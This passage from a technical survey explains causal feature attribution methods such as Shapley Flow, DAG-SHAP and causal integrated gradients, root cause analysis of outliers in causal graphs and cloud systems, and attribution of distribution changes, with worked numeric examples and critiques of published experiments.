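| X₁ → prediction | 4 |
| X₁ → X₂ | 4 |
| noise of X₂ → X₂ | 2 |
| X₂ → prediction | 6 |

A variable between the starting variables and the prediction passes on all the credit it receives. X₂, for example, receives 4 points from X₁ and 2 from its own noise, and passes 6 on to the prediction. So any line that separates the starting variables from the prediction crosses arrows whose credits add up to 10. A line next to the prediction crosses the two arrows that enter it. Their credits, 4 for X₁ and 6 for X₂, are the marginal Shapley values. A line next to the starting variables gives 4 + 4 = 8 points to X₁ and 2 to the noise of X₂, which are the asymmetric values with causes first.

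This removes the conflict at the end of the last section, where crediting a cause with its full effect meant taking credit from the variable it affects. Here X₁ is credited with its full effect of 8 points and X₂ with its full effect of 6. The two effects don't need to add up to 10. They add up to 14 because 4 of the points pass through both variables and are counted in both effects.

Wang and colleagues prove that only this method satisfies four conditions. Three are versions of the efficiency, linearity and null player conditions. The fourth, boundary consistency, requires an arrow's credit to stay the same wherever one draws the line between the data and the model. Without it, describing the inside of a model in more detail could change the credits of arrows outside it. The depth-first order guarantees this consistency.

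They first tested the method on linear models, using a random graph with 10 nodes and a health survey of 9,932 people with 18 measurements each. For 1,000 test cases from each dataset, they compared the credits with each variable's true direct and indirect effects. Shapley Flow made no errors. Marginal values were exact for direct effects, but their average errors for indirect effects were 0.8 on the survey and 1.1 on the random graph. Asymmetric values had average errors of 1.5 on the survey and 1.2 on the random graph for direct effects, and 0.6 on the survey and 1.1 on the random graph for indirect effects.

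These results mainly show that the software works, because the arrow credits in a linear model equal the true effects by construction, and a method that reports one number per variable cannot match two different effects.

A nonlinear model of the same survey predicts how soon people die, with higher outputs for earlier death. Wang and colleagues explained its output for a 40-year-old by comparing that person with a 35-year-old. Age received a credit of 0.10 under the marginal rule, 0.16 with causes first, and −0.26 under the conditional rule. The negative credit makes being older look protective. It arises because the person's magnesium level is typical of somebody older than 40, so when magnesium is known first, learning the person's real age lowers the estimated risk. Shapley Flow shows age acting both directly and through blood pressure, which accounts for the difference between 0.10 and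 0.16.

Wang and colleagues drew the causal graph for this example themselves and call it an oversimplification. They also added a noise node to every measurement, because the method otherwise assumes that each variable's causes determine it completely. Shapley Flow therefore has the same difficulty with unobserved noise as intrinsic contributions do.

Janzing and colleagues show that their method is a modified version of Shapley Flow. If every variable has a noise node and the method divides uncertainty instead of a prediction, the flow from a noise node into its variable is that variable's intrinsic contribution. In the three-variable chain, X₂ receives 1 unit of variance from X₁ and 1 from its own noise, and sends 2 to X₃. They still prefer their own definition, because Shapley Flow is much more complicated.

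Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, developed a related method, the recursive Shapley value, which tracks how changes in the starting variables spread through a graph. In one of their examples, two starting variables, X₁ and X₂, change from 0 to 1. The other equations are X₃ = 5X₁, X₄ = X₂, X₅ = X₂ and Y = X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄ + 2X₅. Y rises by 10, of which 6 comes from X₁ (1 directly and 5 through X₃) and 4 from X₂ (2 each through X₄ and X₅). There is little room for disagreement about the flow in linear cases like this, but disagreements arise when variables interact.

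### Intervening on one arrow at a time

Sun and colleagues object that, in methods that conserve flow, the variables' credits don't add up to the difference being explained, as with the 8 and 6 points above. They also object that a variable in the middle of the graph gets no credit of its own, because it can only pass on what it receives. The second objection applies to the basic version of Shapley Flow, but not to the version with noise nodes that Wang and colleagues used on real data.

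DAG-SHAP instead uses edge interventions. An edge intervention sets the value sent along one arrow to the variable's value in the case being explained, and leaves the values sent along the variable's other arrows unchanged. For example, we can set the model's season input to summer without letting summer raise the air temperature, or let summer raise the temperature without changing the season input.

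DAG-SHAP fixes the arrows one by one and records how much each changes the expected prediction. An arrow's credit is the average of these changes over every order in which each variable's incoming arrows come before its outgoing ones. A variable's credit is the sum of its outgoing arrows' credits. The arrows' credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the variables' credits do too.

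In the linear example, the arrows X₁ → prediction and X₁ → X₂ get 4 points each, as in Shapley Flow. But X₂ → prediction gets only 2, because fixing X₁ → X₂ has already raised the expected value of X₂ from 0 to 2, and fixing the later arrow only raises it to 3. Credit is not conserved at X₂, since the arrow into it gets 4 points and the arrow out of it gets 2, which is the amount X₂ adds. The totals are 8 for X₁ and 2 for X₂, the same as their asymmetric causal values. The two methods agree whenever all the relationships are linear.

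Adding causes first and using DAG-SHAP can give different credits when a cause interacts with its own effect. In an example by Sun and colleagues, X₂ is X₁ times a random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is X₁ × X₂. Both variables are 1 in the case at hand, and the reference value is 0. With causes first, setting X₁ raises the expected outcome to 1/2, and setting X₂ adds the other 1/2. DAG-SHAP also counts an order in which the arrow from X₂ to the outcome comes before the direct arrow from X₁. In that order, the direct arrow from X₁ raises the outcome from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Including this order changes the credits to 2/3 for X₁ and 1/3 for X₂.

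Sun and colleagues consider X₁ evidently more important here because it acts both directly and through X₂. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the share should be 2/3. If we divide the outcome between X₁ and the noise of X₂, as Shapley Flow does when it includes noise nodes, X₁ gets 3/4 and the noise gets 1/4. All three answers are based on the same equations and differ only in which orders are counted.

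Counting arrows also makes DAG-SHAP's credits jump when an arrow of zero strength is added, though less than asymmetric values do. In the XOR example from the last section, adding such an arrow from X₁ to X₂ changed the asymmetric credits from 1/4 each to 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. DAG-SHAP also gives each feature 1/4 without the arrow. With the arrow, there are three permitted orders, and X₂'s arrow to the prediction comes after X₁'s in two of them, so X₁ gets 1/6 and X₂ gets 1/3.

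Sun and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, census records of income and a dataset of young men's wages. In the simulation, X₁ and X₂ each influence X₃ and X₄, and the outcome is X₁X₃ + X₂X₄. The table gives each method's average error relative to a benchmark when explaining a neural network.

| | Simulation | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
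| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Symmetric causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

The ranking depends entirely on the benchmark. To build it, Sun and colleagues split each variable that has several outgoing arrows into copies with one outgoing arrow each, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added them up. In the simulation, each arrow of the original graph corresponds to one variable in the split graph, and the same orders are permitted, so the benchmark is DAG-SHAP calculated in another way. DAG-SHAP's only error should therefore be estimation error, and repeated runs suggest that random sampling accounts for about half of the 6.84. The experiments show that the algorithm estimates DAG-SHAP values fairly well and that the other definitions give quite different numbers.

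Sun and colleagues left Shapley Flow and the recursive Shapley value out of their comparison because every feature in their data has a contribution of its own. But adding noise nodes to Shapley Flow would have allowed it to account for those contributions.

### Causal Integrated Gradients

All the methods so far average over orders, which becomes slow with thousands of variables. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) replaces the orders with a single continuous path. It builds on integrated gradients, an existing method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with the inputs. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs in a straight line from a baseline b to the case x, multiplies each small change in an input by the model's sensitivity to that input, and adds up the products for each input. The totals for all the inputs always sum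 to F(x) − F(b), where F is the model.

Ordinary integrated gradients give a feature that the model ignores no credit, whatever it causes. The causal version divides each feature's movement into a part that its direct causes predict and a remainder. Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, let sⱼ be the predicted value of feature j given its causes, and let hᵢ be the remainder for feature i. The credit of feature i is

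Rᵢ = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(dhᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ ∫ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα

The first term is the direct part and covers only the movement that the feature's causes do not explain. The second is the indirect part and credits feature i with the movement it produces in each feature j that it directly causes. Poor predictions sⱼ will assign credit to the wrong features, but the total will still be F(x) − F(b).

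In the linear example, x₁ moves by 4 and x₂ by 3, and x₁ predicts 2 of that 3. X₁ gets 4 points directly and 4 indirectly, and X₂ gets 2 for the remainder that x₁ doesn't predict. This result agrees with DAG-SHAP. In the product example, the method gives 3/4 and 1/4, as Shapley Flow does with noise nodes. If X₂ copies X₁, its remainder is always zero, so it gets no credit even if the model relies on both equally.

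However, the formula goes back only one arrow. Suppose X₁ → X₂ → X₃ is a chain of exact copies and the model's only input is X₃. The indirect term for X₂ counts all of X₂'s change, including the part that came from X₁, so X₂ gets all the credit and X₁ gets none. Michiels and colleagues give a more general formula that goes back further, but their software stops at two arrows. That is enough for this chain, but in a longer one the credit would again go to a variable that only passes on a change.

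They first tested the method on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features, in graphs at most two arrows deep. For each case, they ranked the features by credit and compared this with the ranking by actual causal effect, which is how much the prediction would change if a feature were set to its baseline. For features without causes, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did almost as well, and conditional values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse.

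The small gap between the two causal methods is weak evidence that one definition is better. Causal Shapley values were estimated from only 10 random orders, and from 4 in the larger graphs, so some of their error is sampling noise. Restricting the main comparison to features without causes also favours the new method. It credits such features with their whole effect, whereas it gives X₂ in the linear example 2 points although setting X₂ has an effect of 6. Still, the new method performed best when the comparison included all features.

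The other two tests concern genes. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off, so the genes that encode them are plausible upstream causes. In a simulation with about 2,400 genes and a known regulatory network, the causal method was better than every alternative at finding the transcription factors that drove cell development. Versions that went two arrows upstream did better than those that went only one.

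The real data came from about 24,500 blood cells, some of which researchers had exposed to interferon-β, an immune signalling protein. A neural network used the activity of 6,941 genes to predict which cells had been exposed. Nobody knows the true graph for these data, so Michiels and colleagues took one from a database of published interactions. They checked the results against transcription factors that a separate method had identified as responding to interferon. On a standard measure of how highly each method ranked these factors, the causal method scored two to three times as high as ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks.

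In the simulation, the credits change from cell to cell with each cell's stage of development. Michiels and colleagues argue that a fixed graph could not produce this variation by itself, in reply to the concern that any method that pushes credit up a gene network will favour transcription factors.

Michiels and colleagues also report that their method did worse than the two older ones at finding the genes whose activity differs most clearly between exposed and unexposed cells. Of the ten genes ranked highest for each cell type, 94% to 100% showed a significant difference under the older methods, but only 34% to 52% did under the causal one. They attribute the gap to regulators, which often change little themselves while causing large changes in other genes. A biologist looking for a marker of exposure would want the older rankings, and one looking for a gene to switch off would want the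 causal one. The causal ranking could still miss important genes in the middle of the network because, as the researchers acknowledge, it concentrates credit on those at the top.

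## What was the root cause of one abnormal event?

As with regulator genes, when something goes wrong in a factory or a computer network, the variable with the most extreme value is not always the one where the trouble began.

The 2019 version of *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues) gives a small example. X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Y = X + N, where N is independent noise with the same distribution. Somebody sets X to 2, and N happens to be 1, so Y is 3. Y has a standard deviation of √2, so its value is the rarer one, at 3/√2, or about 2.1, standard deviations above its mean, compared with 2 for X. But most of the blame belongs to X, because Y's value is not unusual given X. The noise is at least 1 away from zero about a third of the time.

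### Outlier scores

Comparing two variables requires a common scale for how extreme they are. Counting standard deviations can mislead when a variable isn't normally distributed. Suppose X is standard normal and Y = X³, with no noise. When X is 3, Y is 27, which is almost 7 standard deviations from its mean. Y looks much more extreme than X, although it contains the same information.

Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues therefore base the score on a tail probability:

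S(x) = −log P( g(X) ≥ g(x) )

Here g is any measure of how unusual a value is, such as its distance from the average. A score of 3 means that values at least this unusual occur with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. In the cubic example, X and Y both have a tail probability of 0.27% and a score of 5.9.

The conditional outlier score uses the same formula, but with the variable's distribution given the values of its direct causes. For the first example, the scores are:

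| | Ordinary score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| X = 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Y = 3 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

X has no causes in the graph, so its two scores are equal. The ordinary score ranks Y first, but the conditional score ranks X first. A variable's conditional score conditions only on its causes, because how well its value fits its effects is irrelevant to where the anomaly began.

To test the idea, the 2019 paper simulated 190 random causal graphs of 18 variables each. Each variable had a 15% chance of a fault, which added a multiple of the noise's standard deviation to its equation. Conditional scores identified the faulty variables better than ordinary scores at every fault size. This is expected, because the simulation defines a root cause as a variable with shifted noise, which is what the conditional score measures. But the test also shows that the advantage remains when the equations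 have to be estimated from data.

The paper also looks at real river flows in England. On 16 March 2019, the flow at a station just below the meeting point of three rivers was 9.58 standard deviations from its average, but only 2.39 from the value expected given the flows at three upstream stations. Three days earlier, all four stations had high conditional scores, possibly because of heavy rain. Rain is not in the graph, so the analysis can only attribute the anomalies to the stations.

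### Dividing the score among the noise terms

Conditional scores show which variables behaved strangely, but not how much each one mattered to the outlier that somebody wants to explain. For that, Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues use Shapley values. The players are the noise terms, as in intrinsic causal contributions, but the total to divide is the outlier score of one event:

1. Fit the structural causal model to data from normal operation, and use its equations to recover the value of each noise term in the abnormal case.
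2. Choose some noise terms, redraw them from their usual distributions, and keep the others at their recovered values. Calculate the probability that the target is still at least as extreme as it was.
3. Redraw one more noise term. Its contribution is the resulting fall in the logarithm of that probability.
4. Average each term's contribution over all orders of redrawing.

If nobody redraws anything, the target is certain to be as extreme as it was, and the probability is 1. If every term is redrawn, the probability is the ordinary tail probability. The credits therefore add up to the target's outlier score. In the first example, the probabilities are:

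| Redrawn noise | Chance that Y is at least 3 from its average | Minus the log |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 |
| X only | 0.023 | 3.78 |
| N only | 0.159 | 1.84 |
| both | 0.034 | 3.38 |

Redrawing X first gives X a credit of 3.78 and Y's own noise, N, a credit of −0.40. Redrawing N first gives X 1.54 and N 1.84. Averaged over the two orders, X gets 2.66 and N gets 0.72, which add up to Y's score of 3.38.

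The 2022 conference version of *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, by Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, illustrates the credits with an alarm that sounds only when two independent events coincide. One event has a probability of 1/2 and gets a credit of log 2 = 0.7, while the other has a probability of 1/100 and gets log 100 = 4.6. Both events were necessary, but the rare one gets most of the credit. Similarly, something that happens every week cannot explain an unexpected crash in the Dow Jones index.

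The method can also give equal credit to terms that contribute very different amounts. Suppose Y = 10X + N, X and N are both 2, and only high values count as extreme. X supplies 20 of Y's 22 units, yet X and N get equal credit. Replacing N with a typical value lowers Y only to about 20, but 20 is less extreme than 22, so the method counts the outlier as gone. (An algebra slip in the paper's appendix makes the two credits look unequal.) Budhathoki and colleagues say the method could count a slightly smaller outlier as the same event, but they decided against adding the extra setting this would require. They expect the problem to fade quickly in larger graphs, where other noise terms hide such small changes.

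Budhathoki and colleagues ran simulations on 1,000 random graphs with linear equations. For each graph, they created 10 test cases by setting between one and five noise terms to values 3 to 5 standard deviations above average. They compared the Shapley ranking with a ranking by ordinary z-score, the number of standard deviations from the average. The Shapley ranking was closer to the true order of importance, regardless of how many top-ranked variables they counted. Its accuracy fell when they deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the arrows before fitting the model, but it never did worse than the z-scores. The fitted equations always had the correct linear form, and they warn that the method may not give sensible results if the form is badly wrong.

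### Avoiding predictions far outside the data

*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) lists three practical problems with this method. It needs a causal graph with an equation for every variable, uses those equations where there are hardly any data, and must average over many orders. Budhathoki and colleagues report that an exact calculation takes minutes for up to tens of variables and is intractable for more.

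The second problem can lead an analyst to rule out the true root cause. Suppose the true equation is Y = X² plus a little noise, and X normally lies between 0 and 1. The line Y = X differs from X² by at most 0.25 in that range, so an analyst might reasonably use it. Then a fault sends X to 5 and Y to 25. The line predicts 5, so the analyst attributes the remaining 20 to noise in Y. To find out whether a normal X would have prevented the outlier, the analyst sets X to 0.5, keeps the noise estimate of 20 and gets 20.5. Y still looks abnormal, so X appears not to be the root cause.

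Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions*, avoid this step. They count a variable as a root cause only if it is abnormal while its direct causes are normal, and if giving it a normal value brings the target back to normal. The second condition excludes abnormal variables that hardly affect the target. To check it, they draw fresh noise from its usual distribution instead of recovering the noise of the actual event. In the example, this gives a Y of about 0.5, close to the true 0.25. The fitted equation has to be accurate only for normal values of X.

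The interventional estimate discards the event's actual noise, so it no longer describes that particular event. For chains of variables with additive noise, Nagalapatti and colleagues prove bounds on the errors of both estimates. The bound for the counterfactual estimate grows with the distance between the normal and abnormal distributions, which is large for outliers by definition. The bound for the interventional estimate depends instead on how much the noise usually varies. Counterfactuals can therefore be better if the noise is large and the fitted equations extrapolate well, and the experiments include cases where each estimate is better. The new method identified root causes more accurately than nine existing methods on simulated data and on PetShop, a set of faults in a cloud application with a known causal graph.

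The fault may also lie in a connection, such as a router that slows traffic between two healthy servers. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) gives every arrow its own noise term and estimates how far the arrow's strength has moved from normal. It replaces the average over orders with integrated gradients, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of variables and arrows. However, *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) points out that this method works only for linear relationships with Gaussian noise.

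### When the graph or the equations are missing

Okati and colleagues simplify the task by assuming that a single broken mechanism caused the outlier. The other variables are then unlikely to get much credit, so there is no need to calculate each variable's share precisely or to average over the orders in which variables are redrawn. Redrawing Y's noise while keeping X at its actual value means sampling Y from its usual distribution given X, which doesn't require an equation. Redrawing X while keeping Y's noise does require one. Okati and colleagues therefore redraw effects before their causes.

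This shortcut works only when one cause dominates. In the first example, redrawing Y's noise first gives 1.84 to Y and 1.54 to X, which is the wrong ranking. If X had been 10 instead of 2, Y would still get 1.84, but X would get about 31.

An even simpler approach, common in cloud computing, uses only the graph and a list of abnormal variables. It treats an abnormal variable as a root cause if none of its direct causes is abnormal. This requires a cut-off for what counts as abnormal. The approach's main weakness, identified in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023), is that one abnormal direct cause is enough to rule out a variable, even if that variable has a fault of its own. Okati and colleagues propose a variant called Smooth Traversal, which still needs the graph but not the equations.

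If even the graph is missing, they suggest taking the variable with the highest ordinary outlier score. That seems to repeat the mistake from the start of this section, but an inequality limits how large the mistake usually is:

P( S(Y) ≥ c + δ | S(X) ≥ c ) ≤ e^(−δ)

For example, if X has a score of at least 5, the chance that Y scores 8 or more is at most 5%, because Y rarely scores that high at all. A weak outlier is therefore unlikely to produce a much stronger one, although Y commonly scores slightly higher than X, such as 3.4 when X scores 3.1.

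The inequality holds whichever variable is the cause, but using it to find causes requires X and Y to have no common cause. Suppose a warehouse receives 100 orders on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, and ships as many items as it has orders, with an error whose standard deviation is 1. One day it gets exactly 100 orders but ships only 95 items. Shipments are half a standard deviation below average, while growth in the backlog is 5 standard deviations above average. Ranking by score therefore identifies the backlog as the root cause. The conditional score correctly identifies the shipments, which are 5 standard deviations too low given the orders. The ranking fails because orders affect the backlog both directly and through shipments.

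In the published version, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) prove that weak anomalies are unlikely to cause stronger ones in polytrees, which are graphs where at most one route connects any two variables. The warehouse has two routes from orders to backlog, so it is not a polytree. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses the same principle to reject proposed graphs that cannot explain how an outlier spread.

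### Feedback loops

All these methods assume that no variable can influence itself through others, but genes regulate one another in loops, and computer services that retry failed requests can also form loops. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) presents a method that handles such loops without knowing the graph. The method assumes linear equations that stay the same during the fault, apart from a large disturbance added at each root cause.

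Their method multiplies the abnormal values by the inverse of the covariance matrix from normal operation. Each resulting entry measures how far a variable is from what all the others would predict. In the model Y = X + N, the matrix turns the values (x, y) into (2x − y, y − x). The two possible faults then look different:

- A disturbance of 10 at X also raises Y by 10. The values (10, 10) become (10, 0), and only X stands out.
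- A disturbance of 10 at Y leaves X alone. The values (0, 10) become (−10, 10), and both stand out.

Schkoda and Janzing prove that, with rare exceptions such as two disturbances that cancel, only root causes and their direct causes can stand out. They then drop any variable whose original value was normal, which removes X in the second case. If there is a single root cause and no loops, only that root cause remains. With loops, direct causes that the root cause influences in return can also remain. Dropping variables with normal values is risky because it would also remove the warehouse's shipments.

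In simulations with 50 or 100 variables, the method was more accurate than ranking by anomaly score, especially when there were loops. With 50 variables and no loops, it was as accurate as an earlier method based on the Cholesky decomposition, and it was more accurate in the other settings. With 100 variables, its fastest version took 1.6 seconds on average, compared with more than three hours for the earlier method.

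### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can make a healthy variable look faulty. Suppose unrecorded traffic affects both a cache X and a response time Y. In normal operation, X contains information about traffic, which helps predict Y. If a fault makes X behave randomly, X loses that information and its relationship with Y changes. A conditional score or test may then wrongly identify Y as the root cause, even though Y's mechanism hasn't changed.

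In *Beyond Conditional Independence*, Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026) deal with this by searching for complete explanations. They train a pair of neural causal models, one to reproduce normal data and one to reproduce abnormal data, and allow hidden causes in both. For each variable, they force its mechanism to be the same in both models but let the others differ. If no such pair can reproduce the data, that variable's mechanism must have changed; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. In practice the fit is never perfect, so they rank the variables by how poorly the constrained models fit the data.

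In simulated systems with six observed and four hidden variables, three of the observed variables were root causes. When hidden influences were strong, the method ranked exactly those three first in 84% of cases, compared with 65% for the best alternative. The method was also tested on a light tunnel, a physical test rig with a known causal graph. When the root cause was among the recorded variables, the method found it in 88% of cases, while one competitor found it in every case. When the root cause was hidden and the task was to find the variables it directly affects, the method scored about 85%, compared with about 73% for the next best.

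Training these models takes many abnormal observations, so the method suits a persistent fault better than a single abnormal reading. This makes the problem similar to explaining a shift in a whole distribution.

### A bad reading or a real change?

Sometimes an abnormal value is only a recording error. In a factory, a strange pressure reading may call for a new sensor if the sensor is faulty, or for an emergency shutdown if the pressure itself is abnormal. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) separates these cases by distinguishing a variable's true value from its recorded value. A measurement anomaly changes only the recorded value, while a mechanistic anomaly changes the true value, so its effects can spread to other variables.

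Suppose X, Y and Z form a chain in which each variable is normally about equal to the one before. If the recorded values are 10, 4 and 10, a wrong reading of Y is the simplest explanation, because the alternative is two broken mechanisms whose effects happen to cancel. If they are 10, 4 and 4, Y really fell. The last variable in a chain has no effects to check, so no amount of data can show whether an abnormal value there is real or a measurement error. This test also fails if the system acts on the recorded value, as a thermostat does, because a reading error then changes later variables too.

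The CALI algorithm starts by treating every record as normal. It adds an anomaly of either type only if doing so raises the record's likelihood enough to justify the added complexity. Unlike most methods in this section, it does not need a separate set of clean data.

On the light-tunnel data, CALI found 90% of the root causes of medium-strength anomalies when it had the true graph, but did worse with a graph estimated from data. For strong anomalies, a method that ignores causal structure matched CALI with the true graph and beat CALI with the estimated one. Suhr and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the graph is only two arrows deep, so there is little propagation to trace.

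CALI was also run on 5,000 taxi trips in New York. One record showed a trip of 9.4 miles in 12 seconds, with a fare of $2.50 and almost identical start and end points. CALI classified the distance as a measurement error. It classified a $52 fare for a 1.8-mile trip as a mechanistic anomaly, but this was the flat fare for John F. Kennedy airport. Nothing had gone wrong, so a mechanistic anomaly means only that the usual rule did not apply.

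### Do causal methods beat simple ranking?

Much of the testing on real systems uses cloud applications built from many small services. Researchers overload a service or cause another fault, record measurements such as processor use and response time, and check whether a method can identify the faulty service. The PetShop dataset covers 41 services. A larger collection, RCAEval, combines four synthetic datasets with data from faults in three applications: Sock Shop, Online Boutique and Train Ticket, a booking system with 64 services.

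*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) uses RCAEval to compare 21 root-cause methods and nine ways to infer a causal graph, and warns that success on synthetic data may not carry over to real systems. According to Schkoda and Janzing, BARO was the strongest method in that comparison. It ranks variables by how abnormal they are and uses no graph.

Rahman and colleagues tested six methods on 125 faults in each of two applications. The table gives the share of faults for which each method ranked the right service first.

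| Method | Causal graph | Sock Shop | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep causal models | generic | 88% | 78% |
| Ranking by z-score | none | 75% | 70% |
| BARO | none | 74% | 62% |
| CIRCA | true call graph | 65% | 52% |
| RCG | true call graph | 54% | 71% |
| RCD | partly inferred from data | 38% | 49% |

Ranking by z-score beat both methods that had the true call graph on Sock Shop and roughly tied with the better of them on Online Boutique. Only the deep causal models clearly beat z-scores, and only on Sock Shop. Their lead on Online Boutique was too small to rule out chance. If an engineer is willing to check three services, the deep causal models and z-scores are nearly equal, at 99% against 97% on Sock Shop and 90% against 91% on Online Boutique.

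The success of the deep models is also only weak evidence that knowing the causal structure helps. They received a generic graph in which every service influences the one under test and a single hidden cause influences them all, with no information about which of the other services depend on each other. The gain probably comes from modelling the measurements jointly instead of one at a time.

Schkoda and Janzing reached a similar result with their own method, which outperformed 18 of the 21 earlier methods on RCAEval but performed about as well as simple ranking on most of the real cloud data, including PetShop. Nagalapatti and colleagues report a clearer advantage on PetShop for a method that uses the known graph. Such a graph is not always available. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) notes that RCAEval does not supply one and that recording the calls between services slows the system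 down considerably. It also describes a lenient scoring rule, under which naming the database "carts-db" counts as finding a fault in the service "carts".

These benchmarks suit simple ranking because researchers usually inject one strong fault at a time, and a fault such as an overloaded processor shows up directly in the faulty service's own measurements. Ranking does much worse when several faults of different sizes occur together. Rahman and colleagues simulated systems of ten variables in which faults grew larger further downstream, so a variable that was not a root cause often shifted more than one that was. The two ranking methods each found the exact set of root causes in 14% of cases, compared with 28% to 36% for the older causal methods and 54% for the deep models.

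Schkoda and Janzing tested causal methods on real data from 57 patients with genetic diseases, using the activity of 19,737 genes and one abnormal sample per patient. Their method and the Cholesky method both clearly outperformed ranking by anomaly score, and neither needed a known graph.

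## What made an average change between two periods?

A shop's average daily sales can fall from one month to the next without any single day being abnormal. To explain the fall, an analyst has to compare the records from both periods. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difference to mechanisms. The method can also compare two groups of people or two places.

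It relies on the fact that a causal graph splits the joint distribution into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ)

Each factor is one variable's mechanism. Budhathoki and colleagues assume that the graph stays the same and that any mechanism can change without the others. For example, a shop can change how it sets prices without changing how customers respond to a given price. The method has four steps:

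1. Estimate every mechanism twice, once from each period's data.
2. Start with all the old mechanisms, replace one with its new version, and calculate the target's new average.
3. Replace the others one at a time, crediting each mechanism with the change that its replacement causes.
4. Repeat this for every order of replacement and average the credits.

Suppose Y equals X times a multiplier. If the mean of X rises from 10 to 12 and the multiplier rises from 2 to 3, the mean of Y rises from 20 to 36.

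| Replaced first | Credit to X | Credit to the mechanism of Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 (from 20 to 24) | 12 (from 24 to 36) |
| Mechanism of Y | 6 (from 30 to 36) | 10 (from 20 to 30) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 11 |

The two orders give attributions that differ by 2 points because the higher multiple also applies to the 2 extra units of X, and each order attributes this extra amount to whichever mechanism it changes second. The means of 24 and 30 are for combinations of old and new mechanisms that never occurred, so they have to be calculated from the estimated mechanisms.

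If the multiple had stayed at 2, the mean of Y would still have risen from 20 to 24, but replacing Y's mechanism with an identical one would change nothing in either order. X would therefore get all 4 points. Comparing each variable's average before and after would have flagged both X and Y.

The target can also be a median or a variance. If the question is how much the whole joint distribution changed, the change can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence is already a sum of one term per mechanism, so the mechanisms don't need to be ordered.

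### Two accounts of the pay gap

Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to 30,718 American census records from 1994, comparing men and women instead of two periods. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The method attributed almost all of the difference between men and women to the mechanism of occupation, which is how people with a given education are spread across occupations.

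*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) used the same graph for 32,519 employed people in a 2015 survey and got a different answer. Women earned $7.91 (24%) less an hour than men. The paper attributed most of this gap to the wage mechanism, meaning that men and women with the same education and occupation were paid differently. Education narrowed the gap because the women were slightly better educated, but occupation widened it slightly more than education narrowed it.

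The two studies differ in year, sample and measure of pay, so both could be right. But the second result is harder to act on than it looks, because the mechanism of wages includes every influence on wages missing from the graph. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues mention work experience, discrimination and bargaining as candidates.

### Should upstream mechanisms change first?

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026), which shares Janzing and Blöbaum as authors with the 2021 paper, criticizes the 2021 method after trying it on data from a large online marketplace. The practical complaints are that the method takes minutes for 30 to 40 variables, its credits often don't add up exactly to the observed change, and a month of daily data is too little for it. It can also show that the conversion rate changed without showing for which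 products. Zhou and colleagues' more basic complaint is that the method averages over orders they consider causally impossible.

Many businesses use simple arithmetic instead. Revenue is units sold times average price, so an analyst can credit units with their change times the new price, and price with its change times the old number of units. Zhou and colleagues build a "metric tree" by splitting each component into its own components and repeating the calculation. This method is fast, and the credits always sum to the total change in revenue, but it ignores any effect of price on units.

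That omission can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the price rises from 10 to 12 and units sold fall from 100 to 90, so revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,080. In the old period, each price increase of 1 reduced sales by 10 units, so sales would have been 80 units at a price of 12. Demand must therefore have strengthened by 10 units at any given price.

| | Credit to price | Credit to units |
|---|---|---|
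| Metric tree | +200 | −120 |
| 2021 method (both orders) | −30 | +110 |
| 2026 method (price first) | −40 | +120 |

According to the metric tree, the higher price helped and weak sales hurt. Both causal methods give the opposite result, because the higher price alone would have reduced revenue to 960.

The 2026 method keeps the metric tree and adds causal arrows only where experts are confident of them. For each arrow it learns the old relationship, here between price and units, and then calculates

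credit to units = average of (actual units − units the old relationship predicts at the new price) × new price

This gives (90 − 80) × 12 = 120, and the rest of the change is due to price. The 2021 method also includes the order in which demand changes first. In that order, stronger demand adds 100 at the old price, and the price increase then subtracts 20.

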